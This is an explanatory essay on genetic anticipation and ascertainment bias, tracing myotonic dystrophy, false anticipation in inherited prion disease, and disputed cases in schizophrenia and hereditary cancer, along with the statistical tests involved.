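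The repeat becomes unstable above 34 copies. The usual explanation, which Soltanzadeh (2022) describes in *Myotonic Dystrophies*, is that the DNA folds into shapes that escape repair while eggs and sperm are forming, and the next generation inherits a longer stretch. GeneReviews cites a study of parents with 50 to 100 repeats in which the median increase was 425 repeats when the father passed on the mutation and 200 when the mother did. A grandfather with nothing worse than cataracts can therefore have a child with muscle disease, and if that child is a daughter, she can have a baby who is ill from birth. Fleischer had described much the same sequence in 1918.

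Penrose was right that breeding experiments offered no support for a gene that worsened with each generation. Harper wrote that even after the discovery, nobody knew of a comparable mutation in mice, fruit flies or any other species used in such experiments. Penrose was wrong to treat that lack of support as evidence about people.

### Why repeat length settled the argument

Penrose's biases all act on the ages at which people fall ill or on the chance that a doctor hears of them. A laboratory can measure repeat length without waiting for symptoms or a diagnosis, whether in a newborn or in a healthy man of 40 whose sister is the only patient in the family. The older studies would have had no age at onset to record for him. *Relationship between parental trinucleotide GCT repeat length and severity of myotonic dystrophy* (1993), whose title writes the same repeat starting from a different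 letter, describes a mother with 75 repeats and no symptoms whose child had the congenital disease. The test also removes the long wait for a complementary pair, because two blood samples will show at once if a parent has a long repeat and the child a short one. Similarly, a standardised test of AI models can find a fault before anyone reports an incident.

The repeat could explain anticipation only if it grew between parent and child and if longer repeats went with earlier onset. Ashizawa, Dubel and colleagues (1992) tested both conditions in *Anticipation in myotonic dystrophy: II*, the molecular companion to the study of nine families. All 62 patients had the expansion, and those with longer repeats tended to fall ill younger. In 36 of 43 parent-child pairs, the child had fallen ill in an earlier decade of life than the parent, and the repeat had grown in 32 of those 36.

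A related disease shows that both links are necessary. Myotonic dystrophy type 2 comes from a repeat expansion in another gene. According to Soltanzadeh, that repeat usually shrinks in the next generation, and its length does not correlate with the age of onset. Doctors do not see anticipation in type 2, so an unstable repeat is not enough by itself to cause it.

A DNA test does not correct for the way researchers choose families, however. If they find a family through a baby with congenital disease, they have selected a parent and child between whom the repeat probably grew a great deal. Better evidence of growth comes from comparisons that involve no second generation, so that no child has to be noticed. Harper reports that in men with Huntington's disease, sperm generally contained longer repeats than blood from the same man.

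Testing people regardless of symptoms also shows how much the clinics had missed. *Population-Based Prevalence of Myotonic Dystrophy Type 1* (Johnson, Butterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured the repeat in dried blood from 50,382 consecutive births in New York State. It found 24 babies with 50 or more copies, about one in 2,100, which is up to five times earlier estimates of the disease's prevalence. Sixteen of the 24 had no more than 150 copies and will probably have mild disease that starts late, if they notice it at all, so they are the people Penrose expected doctors to overlook.

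### When the repeat shrinks

The repeat sometimes shrinks. *Characteristics of intergenerational contractions of the CTG repeat in myotonic dystrophy* (Ashizawa et al., 1994) compared blood from 1,489 parent-child pairs and found a shorter repeat in the child in 95 of them, or 6.4 per cent. If length varied at random between generations, it should have fallen about as often as it rose. These 95 pairs are the closest anyone has found to Penrose's complementary pairs, but they are far too few to fit that pattern.

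The clinical findings in those families are harder to fit into a simple account of anticipation. The researchers had enough clinical information to judge 56 of the 95 pairs. In 27 of these (48 per cent), the child still seemed to have fallen ill earlier than the parent. In none was it clear that a child without symptoms would fall ill later than the parent had, although later onset should have been common going by the blood tests alone.

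Observation bias can account for some of this, because children who will fall ill late may still be healthy when researchers examine them. Families who know the disease also look out for it. In a 1970 study that Höweler cites, Bundey and Carter found an average age of onset of 17 among affected relatives and 27 among index patients. They thought this was partly because doctors diagnose the disease sooner when they already know of a case in the family.

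The pairs with shrinking repeats therefore resemble a negative control, since growth of the repeat cannot explain a trend among them. The control is imperfect, because a shorter repeat in the child's blood than in the parent's does not prove that the child inherited a shorter one. Ashizawa, Dubel and Harati, in *Somatic instability of ctg repeat in myotonic dystrophy*, found in five patients that the repeat was much longer in muscle than in blood. The repeat also keeps growing as a person ages. Suppose a mother inherited 300 copies and has 450 in her blood at 60, while her son inherited 350 and has 400 at 20. The laboratory would record a contraction of 50, although the son inherited 50 more copies than his mother did. Goñi Ros, Sienes Bailo and colleagues (2023), in *No increase in the CTG repeat size during transmission from parent with expanded allele*, also found a family in which the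 limitations of the test had produced a false contraction.

The parent's sex also made a large difference. When the repeat seemed to have shrunk, the child fell ill earlier in 85 per cent of the pairs with an affected mother but in only 37 per cent of those with an affected father. There is no obvious reason why a tendency to notice early cases would vary that much with the parent's sex, so bias probably explains only some of the 27 pairs.

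Real anticipation and a false appearance of it can add together in the same families, and proof of the mechanism does not show how large each is. Höweler's data may contain an example. Across all 78 parent-child pairs, the average gap in age of onset was about 33 years when the father passed on the disease and 25 when the mother did. Small repeats grow more when fathers pass them on. But men who fell ill young also had far fewer children than women who did, so affected fathers were more strongly selected for late onset, as Pearson and Penrose had argued. Either process would widen the gap for fathers, and ages of onset alone cannot show how much each contributed.

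DNA testing has since changed which patients are recorded. *Epidemiological surveillance of myotonic dystrophy type 1*, which covers 25 years in a region of Quebec where the disease is unusually common, describes a patient population that has become older and includes more mild cases. Births to affected families have fallen, partly because of genetic counselling, and predictive tests have identified mildly affected people whom doctors would once have missed. From the patient lists alone, someone could conclude that the disease itself was becoming milder.

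## How a false trend arose in inherited prion disease

After researchers found the repeat expansion behind myotonic dystrophy, geneticists could no longer assume that a report of anticipation was a mistake. Three groups later reported it in an inherited form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disorder, but there the pattern turned out to be false. It shrank as other researchers recovered some of the missing cases.

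In Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a normal brain protein misfolds into a shape called a prion, which makes other copies misfold too. Most patients have no mutation. The most common inherited form comes from E200K, a mutation that changes one amino acid in the protein. Most people who inherit it fall ill, typically in their sixties, and die about seven months later. Because age at onset and age at death are nearly the same, researchers use whichever they know.

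### A gap with no apparent cause

The first report of the disease appearing earlier in successive generations came from Israel in 1999. In 2012 the Slovak researcher Eva Mitrova told a conference for affected families that it was starting 12 years earlier in each generation. The most detailed report concerned a cluster of families in Calabria, in southern Italy. Pocchiari, Poleggi and colleagues (2013), in *Age at Death of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in Subsequent Family Generation*, compared the ages at which 41 people had died of CJD with the ages their parents had reached. In 36 of the pairs, the child had died younger. The average difference was 12.1 years, and it rose to 14.8 in the 26 pairs whose parent had CJD or was known to carry the mutation. Across the three reports, the gap was roughly 7 to 14 years.

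Pocchiari and colleagues knew Penrose's objection. They had included every E200K case from the cluster that reached the Italian CJD registry, whatever the patient's age or family history, and they thought this made selection bias very unlikely. But every child in their comparison had CJD, while only 12 of the 34 parents did. The comparison could therefore include a parent who carried the mutation and was still healthy at 85, but it excluded any child who carried it and was still healthy at 60.

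They also had no mechanism to offer. E200K is a change to a single DNA letter, so it has no repeat that could grow between parent and child. They considered other genes, metals in the Calabrian soil, and medical procedures that can transmit prions, but the patients' records showed none of those procedures. The soil was an unlikely cause because the gap was just as large, at 14.1 years, in nine parent-child pairs in which the child had moved to northern Italy. As far as anyone knows, children also could not have caught the disease while caring for a sick parent, because prions have passed between people only through cannibalism, blood transfusion, and contaminated instruments or tissue.

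The lack of a mechanism was weak evidence against the claim, since Penrose had wrongly relied on a similar argument about myotonic dystrophy. The ages of onset gave a better reason for doubt. If onset came 12 years earlier in each generation, it would drop from age 64 to 28 in three generations, and soon afterwards children would fall ill. Minikel, Zerr and colleagues (2014), in *Ascertainment bias causes false signal of anticipation in genetic prion disease*, point out that no childhood cases have appeared in E200K families.

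Eric Minikel had a personal reason to look into the claim. His wife had inherited a different mutation in the same gene from her mother, who died at 52 (Minikel, 2014, *A cautionary tale of ascertainment bias in genetic disease age of onset*). If anticipation of this size applied to her too, she could expect to live to about 40. Minikel worked in a laboratory that studied Huntington's disease and knew how researchers usually find such families.

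### Two families and one window

Researchers first reported the E200K mutation in 1989, and most countries began systematic surveillance for CJD a few years later. Anyone collecting families in 2013 therefore had about 25 years of good records. This period was the ascertainment window, the calendar years in which researchers could notice and record cases.

Minikel imagines two families. In both, the parent was born in 1940 and the child in 1970, and both carry the mutation. In the first family, the parent dies at 60 in 2000 and the child at 40 in 2010, and doctors would probably diagnose both. In the second family, the parent dies at 40 in 1980, before anyone could test for the mutation, and the child will die at 60 in 2030. In 2013 that child is a healthy woman of 43 who may not know she carries the mutation.

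If age of onset does not change between generations, both kinds of family are equally common, but only the first can appear in the data. The second is one of Penrose's complementary pairs. A short calculation shows why it is missing:

**parent's onset age − child's onset age = years between their births − years from the parent's onset to the child's**

For the first family this gives 30 − 10, or 20 years of apparent anticipation. For the second it gives 30 − 50, or −20. A 25-year window cannot include both onsets in the second family, because they are 50 years apart. Parents in these families were on average 28 years older than their children, so in a typical recorded pair the child had to fall ill at least three years younger than the parent did. A registry that has existed for only 25 years therefore over-represents parents and children who fall ill close together in time, a bias Penrose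 had described, even if its staff record every case that comes to them.

To find out how large the false gap could be, Minikel and colleagues simulated 100,000 parent-child pairs. They drew the ages of onset for both generations from the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on 64 with a standard deviation of 10 years, so the data contained no real anticipation. They set each child's birth about 28 years after the parent's, and used American life tables to remove people who would have died of something else first. The generations did not differ when they counted everyone, but when they kept only pairs in which both people fell ill between 1989 and 2013, the children fell ill 17 years younger than their parents.

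Real studies of rare diseases are much smaller, so the researchers ran the simulation another 1,000 times with 100 recorded pairs in each run. The false gap averaged 16.4 years and was statistically significant every time. So the window alone could produce a larger gap than any of the three groups had reported.

Truncation is the complete absence of cases outside the observable range. Here it produced a large gap only when it operated at both ends of the window. When the researchers removed only onsets after 2013, the gap was just 0.37 years, because their simulated families went back to 1700 and complete older pairs far outnumbered the incomplete recent ones.

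They then tried to recover earlier cases in two ways, by opening the window sooner and by asking each patient's family about relatives who had fallen ill before it opened. Because families forget, in some versions they lowered the chance of learning about a relative by five percentage points, or one, for each year between the relative's illness and the window's opening. The table gives the average false gap in years.

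| Window opens | No earlier relatives found | Chance falls 5 points a year | Chance falls 1 point a year | All earlier relatives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1950 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | not simulated |
| 1880 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | not simulated |

Even a window from 1880 to 2013, longer than any human life, gave a significant false gap in 23 per cent of runs. An exhaustive search of family histories cut that to 5 per cent, the rate expected by chance. Careful questioning of relatives also reduced the false gap more than decades of extra records did. The gap was 2.0 years for a window that opened in 1989 with family histories from relatives who forgot slowly, and 4.9 years for one that opened in 1950 without family histories.

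Researchers can also reduce the problem at the recent end by keeping track of healthy carriers. If a carrier is well at 50, she will be older than that if she develops the disease. Such incomplete information is called censoring, and survival analysis can use it. Without any healthy carriers, the simulated gap was 17 years. Including 20 per cent of them reduced it to 7 years, and including half reduced it to 2. In practice, only 3 to 24 per cent of people at risk of an inherited brain disease choose to have a predictive test, so survival analysis will usually leave much of the false gap.

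### The parallelogram

Suppose we plot each patient's year of birth along the bottom of a graph and their age of onset up the side. The window opened in 1989, so someone born in 1940 can appear only if they fell ill at 49 or later. It closed in 2013, so someone born in 1970 can appear only if they fell ill by 43. The opening and closing dates therefore form two parallel lines that slope down to the right. In *The anticipation parallelogram*, Minikel adds two horizontal lines at 31 and 92, the youngest and oldest known ages of onset for this mutation. Nearly all the recorded patients fall inside the resulting parallelogram.

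Anyone who drew a trend line through those points would conclude that people born later fall ill younger. In the simulation, age of onset appeared to fall by 0.67 years for each later year of birth. A shorter recording period makes the slope steeper. If researchers recorded cases in only one calendar year, each patient's age of onset would be that year minus the year of birth, so it would fall by a full year for each later year of birth.

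The same observation window can make age of onset look inherited. Parents born late have children born late, and only early onsets fall within the window for both. In the simulation, this produced a correlation between parents' and children's ages of onset that would have given heritability estimates of up to 96 per cent, although the ages were unrelated. The correlation disappeared when Minikel and colleagues adjusted for the child's year of birth.

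### Why subgroups did not remove it

Pocchiari and colleagues had tried to test for bias by dividing their 26 best pairs into subgroups by sex, year of birth, year of death, age at death and the parent's age. If better diagnosis in recent years had created the gap, for instance, the gap should have differed between early and late deaths. They found a significant gap in every subgroup, ranging from 9.7 to 18.6 years, and concluded that anticipation was probably real.

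Minikel and colleagues divided 26 simulated pairs in the same way, but did not split them by sex. All eight subgroups showed significant anticipation, from 11 to 26 years, although the simulation contained none.

Dividing the data could not help because the window had already filtered every pair. A parent born in 1907 could enter the data only by falling ill at 82 or later, and their child born in 1935 only by falling ill between 54 and 78. For a parent born in 1937 and a child born in 1965, the ranges are 52 to 76 and 24 to 48. The first pair belongs in the early-birth subgroup and the second in the late one, but in both the child has to be younger at onset. Comparing subgroups can expose a bias only if the bias is weaker in some of them, and it cannot recover data on families that were never recorded.

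### The gap in real families

The simulation showed only that a limited observation window could produce a false trend. To find out what had happened in real families, Minikel and colleagues combined records on 217 people with the mutation from centres in Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States. Of the known years of onset or death, 92 per cent fell between 1989 and 2013.

The centres had seen some patients themselves, or received official reports of them, and had learned of others from relatives. This allowed the researchers to loosen the window in stages:

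| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Centres observed both parent and child | 4 | 28 years |
| Also pairs with one member known through relatives | 20 | 15 years |
| Also pairs with both members known through relatives | 39 | 7 years |

Four pairs are far too few to give a reliable average, and each row includes the pairs above it, so the three averages are not independent. The pairs added at each step are more informative. The averages imply a gap of about 12 years in the 16 pairs added at the second step and roughly none in the 19 added at the third. Some of those 19 children had fallen ill at an older age than their parents. Höweler had searched for such pairs in myotonic dystrophy and found none, but researchers found them in inherited prion disease once they asked about people the centres had never seen.

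The gap also varied by centre. It was 1 year at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where staff usually drew up a three-generation family tree and had learned of 73 per cent of their carriers through relatives. It was 7 years in Britain, 18 in Australia and 31 in Germany. More thorough tracing of families did not always go with a smaller gap, because the British centre had learned of a smaller share of its carriers through relatives than the German one had. The German and Australian figures come from very few pairs.

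Survival analysis gave a difference of 7 years between generations across all four centres, which together knew the genetic status of only 22 per cent of relatives at risk. At UCSF and the British centre, which had tracked the most healthy carriers, the difference was about 1 year and usually not significant. Those two centres already had the smallest gaps, so this result partly repeats the comparison between centres. The samples are too small to rule out a slight real difference between generations, but they do not support one of 7 to 14 years.

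### Deaths from other causes

The family trees also recorded relatives who had died of cancer, heart attacks or accidents. These deaths could serve as a negative control, like Pearson's violent deaths. Among 37 parent-child pairs with no recorded CJD, the children died 14 years younger than their parents.

Some of those people might have had undiagnosed CJD, so Minikel and colleagues narrowed the comparison to people who did not carry the mutation or had clearly died of something else. That left only nine pairs, and the gap grew to 35 years. Pearson's effect partly explained this gap, since some of these people had died young. When they also excluded anyone who had died at 40 or younger, five pairs remained, with a gap of 16 years.

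Five or nine pairs are too few to estimate the size of the bias. They are better evidence of its direction, because life expectancy rose during the twentieth century and the children should, if anything, have lived longer than their parents. The gap among these relatives also cannot simply be subtracted from the gap among CJD patients, because the two groups entered the records differently. A centre heard of the relatives only after someone else in the family had fallen ill.

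### A longer record in Israel

A larger negative control came from Israel, where a registry has recorded CJD since 1954. *Pseudo-anticipation in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is due to a rhomboid-shaped artifact* (Cohen, Kahana and colleagues, 2020) covers 266 patients with inherited CJD from 73 families. Four of its authors had also co-written the 1999 report that first claimed anticipation.

In 52 of the families, more than one generation had fallen ill. The average age of onset was 63.3 in the first generation and 57.0 in the second. This gap of 6.3 years is close to the 4.9 years that Minikel's simulation gave for a window opening in 1950. When Cohen and colleagues plotted the ages against year of birth, they saw the parallelogram, which they called a rhomboid. The registry lacked people who had died young before 1954 and people who would fall ill in the future, late in life.

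Arranging the cases by year of onset instead made the difference between generations disappear. This removes the sloping edges of the parallelogram, because a patient who falls ill at 40 and one who falls ill at 80 can both enter the registry in the same year.

The Israeli patients provided a strong test of anticipation because nearly all of them are thought to descend from one person who carried the mutation. As Minikel explains, patients diagnosed in 2015 are on average one generation further from that ancestor than patients diagnosed in 1995, so real anticipation would make them younger at onset. Instead, the age of onset held steady or rose slightly over the years. He suggests that doctors had become better at recognising the disease in old people. British figures fit that explanation. The recorded rate of CJD without a mutation among people over 80 was about twice as high in 2010–2016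 as in 1995–2004.

The registry also included 145 patients with sporadic CJD, who have no mutation and so no inherited anticipation. Their years of birth and ages of onset fell within the same parallelogram, and their age of onset was similarly steady over time. These patients are a much stronger control than the few deaths in the four-centre study, because they had the same disease and entered the same registry.

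### Carriers followed from health

More recent work avoids the window by starting with healthy people. Lian, Kotobelli and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality of Individuals With PRNP Variants Associated With Prion Disease*, traced 99 Americans who had tested positive for E200K before they had any symptoms. Older estimates, based mainly on reported cases, predicted about 27 deaths over the follow-up period, but the researchers counted 18. They calculated a median age at death of 75, compared with 62 from the older data. Eighteen deaths are not many, and different assumptions about missed or misattributed deaths would put the median between 66 and 78. The study did not compare parents with children, but it suggests that records of known patients had left out many people who fall ill late or never. The explanation for the false gap depends on that omission.

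Claims of anticipation in this disease continued after evidence against it had appeared. *A Patient Homozygous for the E200K Mutation from a Family*, a Slovak case report from 2016, describes a man who died at 29, some 25 years younger than an affected relative in the previous generation, and calls this consistent with anticipation. But he had inherited the mutation from both parents. In *Familial Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease homozygous to the E200K mutation*, Chapman, Kahana and colleagues (2020) found an average onset of 47.5 years in ten Israeli patients with two mutated copies, well below the usual age. None was as young as the Slovak patient, so the second copy may not fully explain his case, but if his relative had only one copy, comparing the two is misleading.

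### Four checks for later studies

Minikel and colleagues ask anyone who studies age of onset in inherited diseases of adulthood to report four things:

1. A chart of the years in which patients fell ill or died. If nearly all the cases fall within a few recent decades, the window is narrow.
2. A test of whether people born later appear to fall ill younger, which would reveal the slope of the parallelogram.
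3. The number of cases that came from family histories, and the share of relatives at risk whom researchers have tested or followed.
4. A test for anticipation in deaths from other causes.

None of the three studies that had claimed anticipation in E200K families reported the first, second or fourth. All four can be adapted to records of AI incidents.

A disease with real anticipation could also fail some of these checks. In myotonic dystrophy, people born later in a family do tend to fall ill younger, but a registry of recent patients would have a narrow window whether or not the repeat was growing. If a check fails, the recorded ages alone cannot show whether the anticipation is real. Minikel doubts that any statistical test can eliminate almost all false anticipation without also missing some real anticipation.

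## Psychiatric illness and hereditary cancer: where the two readings are hard to separate

Mott had argued for anticipation in insanity, and psychiatrists returned to the idea after researchers discovered repeat expansions. Between 1993 and 1995, at least eight groups reported anticipation in schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Cancer specialists also reported it in families with inherited mutations that raise the risk of breast or bowel cancer. Neither field has an accepted counterpart to the growing repeat in myotonic dystrophy. In inherited prion disease, researchers made the pattern disappear by recovering missing cases, but psychiatrists and cancer specialists have not recovered enough to do the same.

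### Schizophrenia in Penrose's own data

In 1944, four years before his paper on myotonic dystrophy, Penrose collected ages of onset for a large sample of families with mental illness. Bassett and Husted (1997), in *Anticipation or ascertainment bias in schizophrenia*, used his data to test for anticipation, which Penrose had argued against. He had sampled broadly, so his data should have been less skewed than most towards young patients with striking illness. Even so, in 137 pairs of a parent and child who both had schizophrenia, the child fell ill a median of 15 years younger than the parent.

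Bassett and Husted then compared aunts and uncles with nieces and nephews, as Julia Bell had done in the 1940s to avoid selecting parents. In 111 such pairs the gap was only 8 years, and the aunts and uncles had fallen ill at a younger median age than the parents. About half of the original gap therefore seems to have come from comparing children with parents. Penrose replied to Bell that siblings tend to fall ill at similar ages, which may account for some of the rest.

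One of Bassett and Husted's results is harder to explain by the choice of parents. If age of onset only varied at random, parents who fell ill unusually young should have children who, on average, fall ill later than they did. Yet in the 31 pairs with an early-onset parent, the children had still fallen ill significantly younger than their parents. The gap was smaller than among late-onset parents, as expected if selection contributed to it. Missing late-onset children could still explain the result, since Penrose's data did not include anyone who was healthy in 1944 and became ill in 1960.

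The study also had two control groups. Eleven pairs with Huntington's disease, in which anticipation is real, showed a significant gap, so the method could detect anticipation. To check whether the method also produced false gaps, Bassett and Husted looked at nine pairs with other diseases. These had a median gap of 5 years, which was not significant. But nine pairs are too few to rule out a false gap of that size, which would be a third of the gap in schizophrenia.

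When Bassett and Husted broadened the diagnosis beyond schizophrenia, the illness also seemed more severe in the younger generation. They concluded that selection had affected the parent-child pairs but that true anticipation was probably present too, and they recommended searching for unstable mutations.

### Earlier illness or earlier treatment

Johnson, Cleary and colleagues (1997), in *Anticipation in Schizophrenia*, studied 33 American families with illness in two successive generations. They interviewed every available relative and recorded three ages for each patient. The table gives the medians for all pairs of relatives with schizophrenia or a closely related psychosis. The older generation includes aunts and uncles as well as parents.

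| | Older generation | Younger generation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic symptoms | 24 | 18 | 6 years |
| First psychiatric treatment | 29 | 18 | 11 years |
| First psychiatric hospital stay | 30 | 20 | 10 years |

The gap between the generations is 11 years if onset means first treatment and 6 years if it means first symptoms. In the older generation, the median age at first treatment was five years above the median age at first symptoms, while in the younger generation the two were the same. Close to half of the 11-year gap therefore reflects faster treatment. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a parent who has had the illness recognises it in a child and seeks help at once. Even the 6-year gap is uncertain, because older patients were recalling events from decades earlier and may have forgotten their first episodes.

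When the researchers left out the aunts and uncles and compared parents with their own children, the gap in age at first symptoms widened from 6 years to 9. This agrees with the result from Penrose's families.

In 49 of 56 pairs the older relative was a woman, probably because men with schizophrenia seldom have children. Women tend to develop schizophrenia later than men, so this imbalance alone would make onset look later in the older generation. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for sex and for the generation through which each family had entered the study. In that model, among people still well at any given age, those in the younger generation were about 2.9 times as likely to fall ill as those in the older generation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The gap remained when the researchers excluded people who had misused cocaine or phencyclidine before their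 first symptoms.

They found no difference in severity, unlike Bassett and Husted. Most of their scales measured how patients had been doing recently rather than over a lifetime, so the finding is weak evidence against worsening.

In 33 families, year of birth and generation rose together so closely that the researchers could not separate their effects in the model. They therefore could not test whether people born later fell ill younger regardless of generation.

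### The search for a repeat in psychiatric illness

Finding a repeat that lengthens from one generation to the next would have resolved most of these difficulties, as it did for myotonic dystrophy. By 1997 three groups had reported unusually long repeats in patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and three others had failed to find them. Johnson and colleagues proposed measuring repeats in affected parents and children from families like those they had studied. Researchers have not since found a repeat that lengthens over generations in families with schizophrenia and explains the earlier onset.

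Studies keep finding the pattern. *Genetic loci associated with an earlier age at onset in multiplex schizophrenia* (2017) compared Taiwanese families with very early onset to those with very late onset. Affected parents in the early-onset families had fallen ill younger than those in the late-onset families, so age of onset runs in families to some extent. In both groups, though, the parents had fallen ill later than their children.

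Inheritance could produce earlier onset without unstable DNA. *Applying polygenic risk scoring for psychiatric disorders to a large family* (2018) describes an extended family with bipolar disorder and depression, in which the age of onset fell by about 4.5 years per generation. The researchers calculated 197 family members' polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia, which add up the small effects of many common genetic variants. The average score rose over the generations. Parents pass on each variant unchanged, but a family can accumulate more of them if its members have children with people who also have a high genetic risk.

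This explanation requires a link between a person's score and age of onset, but the researchers did not find a significant one. The youngest generation also contributed only four patients, whose average age of onset was 13. Any relatives of the same age who will fall ill at 40 were still too young to be counted as patients.

### Lead time in families with a cancer mutation

Doctors can test for the mutations that cause many hereditary cancers. Women with a harmful mutation in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, two genes that help to repair broken DNA, have a lifetime risk of breast cancer of about 60 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for women in general. Lynch syndrome, which mainly causes cancers of the bowel and womb, comes from a mutation in one of four genes that correct copying errors in DNA. A test can identify who is at risk, but it cannot show whether anticipation has occurred, because the mutation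 does not change between generations.

The test also changes what doctors find. When one patient has a mutation, they offer testing to her relatives and screen those who carry it. According to MD Anderson's *Breast Cancer Patients With BRCA Gene Diagnosed Almost Eight Years Earlier* (2011), screening started at 25, or five to ten years before the age at which the youngest affected relative developed cancer. In 2007, American guidelines added magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can find smaller tumours.

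Suppose a mother with a cancer-causing mutation notices a lump at 50. Her daughter inherits the mutation, and her tumour begins at the same age and grows at the same speed, so she would also notice a lump at 50. But because of her mother's illness, she has regular scans, and one of them reveals the tumour at 46. The family record now shows diagnoses at 50 and 46, although the disease began at the same age in both women. The four years between the scan and when the daughter would have noticed the lump are called the lead time.

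Preventive surgery can widen the gap between mothers' and daughters' ages at diagnosis. Take three mothers who notice their cancers at 40, 50 and 60, an average of 50, and three daughters who would notice theirs at the same ages without screening or surgery. Scans find the first two daughters' tumours at 36 and 46. The third daughter has her breasts removed at 45 and never develops the cancer that would have appeared at 60. The daughters with cancer are diagnosed at an average age of 41, nine years younger than the mothers, although scans found each tumour four years early.

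If doctors took this gap for anticipation and began screening at younger ages, they would find some of the next generation's tumours even earlier. Screening can also find slow-growing tumours that would never have caused symptoms, which adds cases to the younger generation of a kind that went undiagnosed in the older one.

Litton, Ready and colleagues (2012), in *Earlier age of onset of BRCA mutation-related cancers in subsequent generations*, began with 132 women with breast cancer and a BRCA mutation. They could pair 106 of them with a relative in the previous generation who had had breast or ovarian cancer. The median age at diagnosis was 42 in the younger generation and 48 in the older, and using a statistical model, they estimated the difference at 7.9 years.

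The study's design favoured finding a gap between the generations' ages at diagnosis. Every woman in the younger generation was a patient at the cancer centre, so excluding index patients, as Höweler had done, would have left no younger women to compare. The oldest age at diagnosis was 55 in the younger generation and 72 in the older. Some of the younger women's sisters and cousins may develop cancer at 65 or 70, but the study could not include them. Litton cautioned that MRI might account for part of the difference and that the women might have misremembered their relatives' ages.

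Lead time does not explain every such gap. *Telomere Length and Genetic Anticipation in Lynch Syndrome* (Seguí, Pineda and colleagues, 2013) compared 65 parents and 30 children with Lynch syndrome, all of whom had had cancer. The children had developed it at an age 12 years younger on average. Doctors had found only five of the parents' cancers and three of the children's during surveillance, and excluding these eight people did not change the result. But the comparison left out carriers who were still healthy, and this omission could have produced a gap even without screening.

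### Telomere shortening as a possible mechanism

Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, get shorter as cells divide. If a mutation made them shorten faster in the cells that become eggs and sperm, each generation might start life with shorter telomeres than the last and develop cancer sooner. Researchers had already proposed this mechanism for dyskeratosis congenita, a rare inherited disease that affects the skin and bone marrow.

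To look for anticipation, Martinez-Delgado, Yanowsky and colleagues first compared the ages at diagnosis of mothers and daughters in 623 Spanish families in *Genetic Anticipation Is Associated with Telomere Shortening in Hereditary Breast Cancer* (2011). Daughters were diagnosed 6.8 years earlier than their mothers in families with *BRCA1* mutations, 12.1 years earlier in those with *BRCA2* mutations, and 12.3 years earlier in the 531 families with neither.

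They then measured telomeres in blood, adjusting for each woman's age. In 19 pairs of a mother and daughter who had both had breast cancer, the daughters' telomeres were significantly shorter than their mothers'. They were also shorter in daughters who had inherited a BRCA mutation from an affected mother but were still healthy, so cancer or its treatment could not be the whole cause. In 16 pairs from unaffected families, the researchers found no significant difference.

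Like repeat length, telomere length does not depend on when a doctor notices the disease, but the individual results fit the proposed mechanism poorly. In four of the 19 mother-daughter pairs, the daughter did not fall ill younger than her mother, yet her telomeres were still shorter. The largest drop was in a pair who both developed cancer at 42. Only one daughter had longer telomeres than her mother, and that pair had the widest gap in age at onset, 59 and 24. That daughter had also had leukaemia, which may have affected the blood measurement. Telomeres may well shorten in these families, but in this small group the shortening was not associated with earlier cancer.

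Fifteen of the 19 pairs also came from families with no known BRCA mutation, so the evidence about BRCA carriers who had developed cancer rested on four pairs.

Later work has not established telomere shortening as the cause of anticipation in BRCA families or Lynch syndrome. One study of Lynch syndrome linked shorter telomeres to earlier cancer in carriers of *MSH2* mutations, but Seguí and colleagues concluded that telomere length alone could not explain the pattern. *The apparent genetic anticipation in PMS2-associated Lynch syndrome families* (ten Broeke, Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues, 2019) adds that prospective studies, which measure telomeres before anyone falls ill, have not reproduced the shortening that others saw in patients with bowel cancer. The cancer may therefore have caused the shortening rather than resulted from it.

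### What the statistical tests assume

Many of these studies relied on a paired t test. The researcher subtracts the child's age of onset from the parent's in each pair, averages the differences and asks whether chance could easily have produced an average so far from zero:

**t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √number of pairs)**

A t value above about 2 usually counts as significant. The test assumes that a pair was equally likely to enter the data whichever member fell ill younger. If that assumption fails, a larger sample makes a false gap look more significant. Suppose selection alone creates an average gap of 5 years, with a standard deviation of 15 years. With 9 pairs, t is 1, which is not significant. With 36 pairs it reaches 2, and with 900 pairs it reaches 10. In the families with no BRCA mutation, Martinez-Delgado and colleagues obtained a p-value with 54 zeros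 after the decimal point, which rules out chance as the explanation but does not rule out selection.

*Risk of hematological malignancies and anticipation in the families of patients* (2025) compares ages at diagnosis across generations in 92 pairs of relatives with lymphoma or other blood cancers. The parents' median age at diagnosis was about 60 and their children's was 32, a highly significant difference. But the median for aunts and uncles was 42, as one would expect if people who fall ill young are less likely to have children. The mix of diseases also differed between generations. Hodgkin lymphoma, which often strikes young adults, made up about half the cases in the younger generation and less than a quarter in the older.

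A fairer test would account for how long each person has been observed. Suppose a parent is now 75 and the child 45. The parent's illness could have begun at any age up to 75, but the child's only up to 45. One remedy is to keep only pairs in which the parent had also fallen ill by 45, though this excludes most pairs. If age of onset is not falling, and nothing else affected which pairs entered the data, the parent should have fallen ill at the younger age about as often as the child.

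In the late 1990s, statisticians developed tests that use the data more efficiently. Veronica Vieland and Jian Huang's method calculates how likely each pair of ages at onset is, given that both people fell ill before the researchers interviewed them. It assumes that the ages follow a particular distribution. Daniel Rabinowitz and Qiong Yang proposed a test that doesn't need that assumption.

Adjusting for age at interview corrects only for illnesses that have not happened yet, not for the absence of parents who fell ill before records began. If a registry is 25 years old, a parent who is now 75 could enter it only by falling ill at 50 or later, and would then be excluded by the filter of onset by 45. *Simulating pedigrees ascertained for multiple disease-affected relatives* (2018) shows that recruiting families with several patients can also produce apparent anticipation by itself. Johnson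 and colleagues had recruited their families in that way.

Penrose had recognised that selection would not bias the results if children's ages of onset matched their parents' closely enough, but Johnson and colleagues found that their data did not meet that condition.

Newer methods analyse whole families instead of pairs. One of them, which von Salomé, Boonstra and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic anticipation in Swedish Lynch syndrome families*, used, can be written as:

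**age at diagnosis = typical age for the family + γ × generation + effects of sex and gene + random variation**

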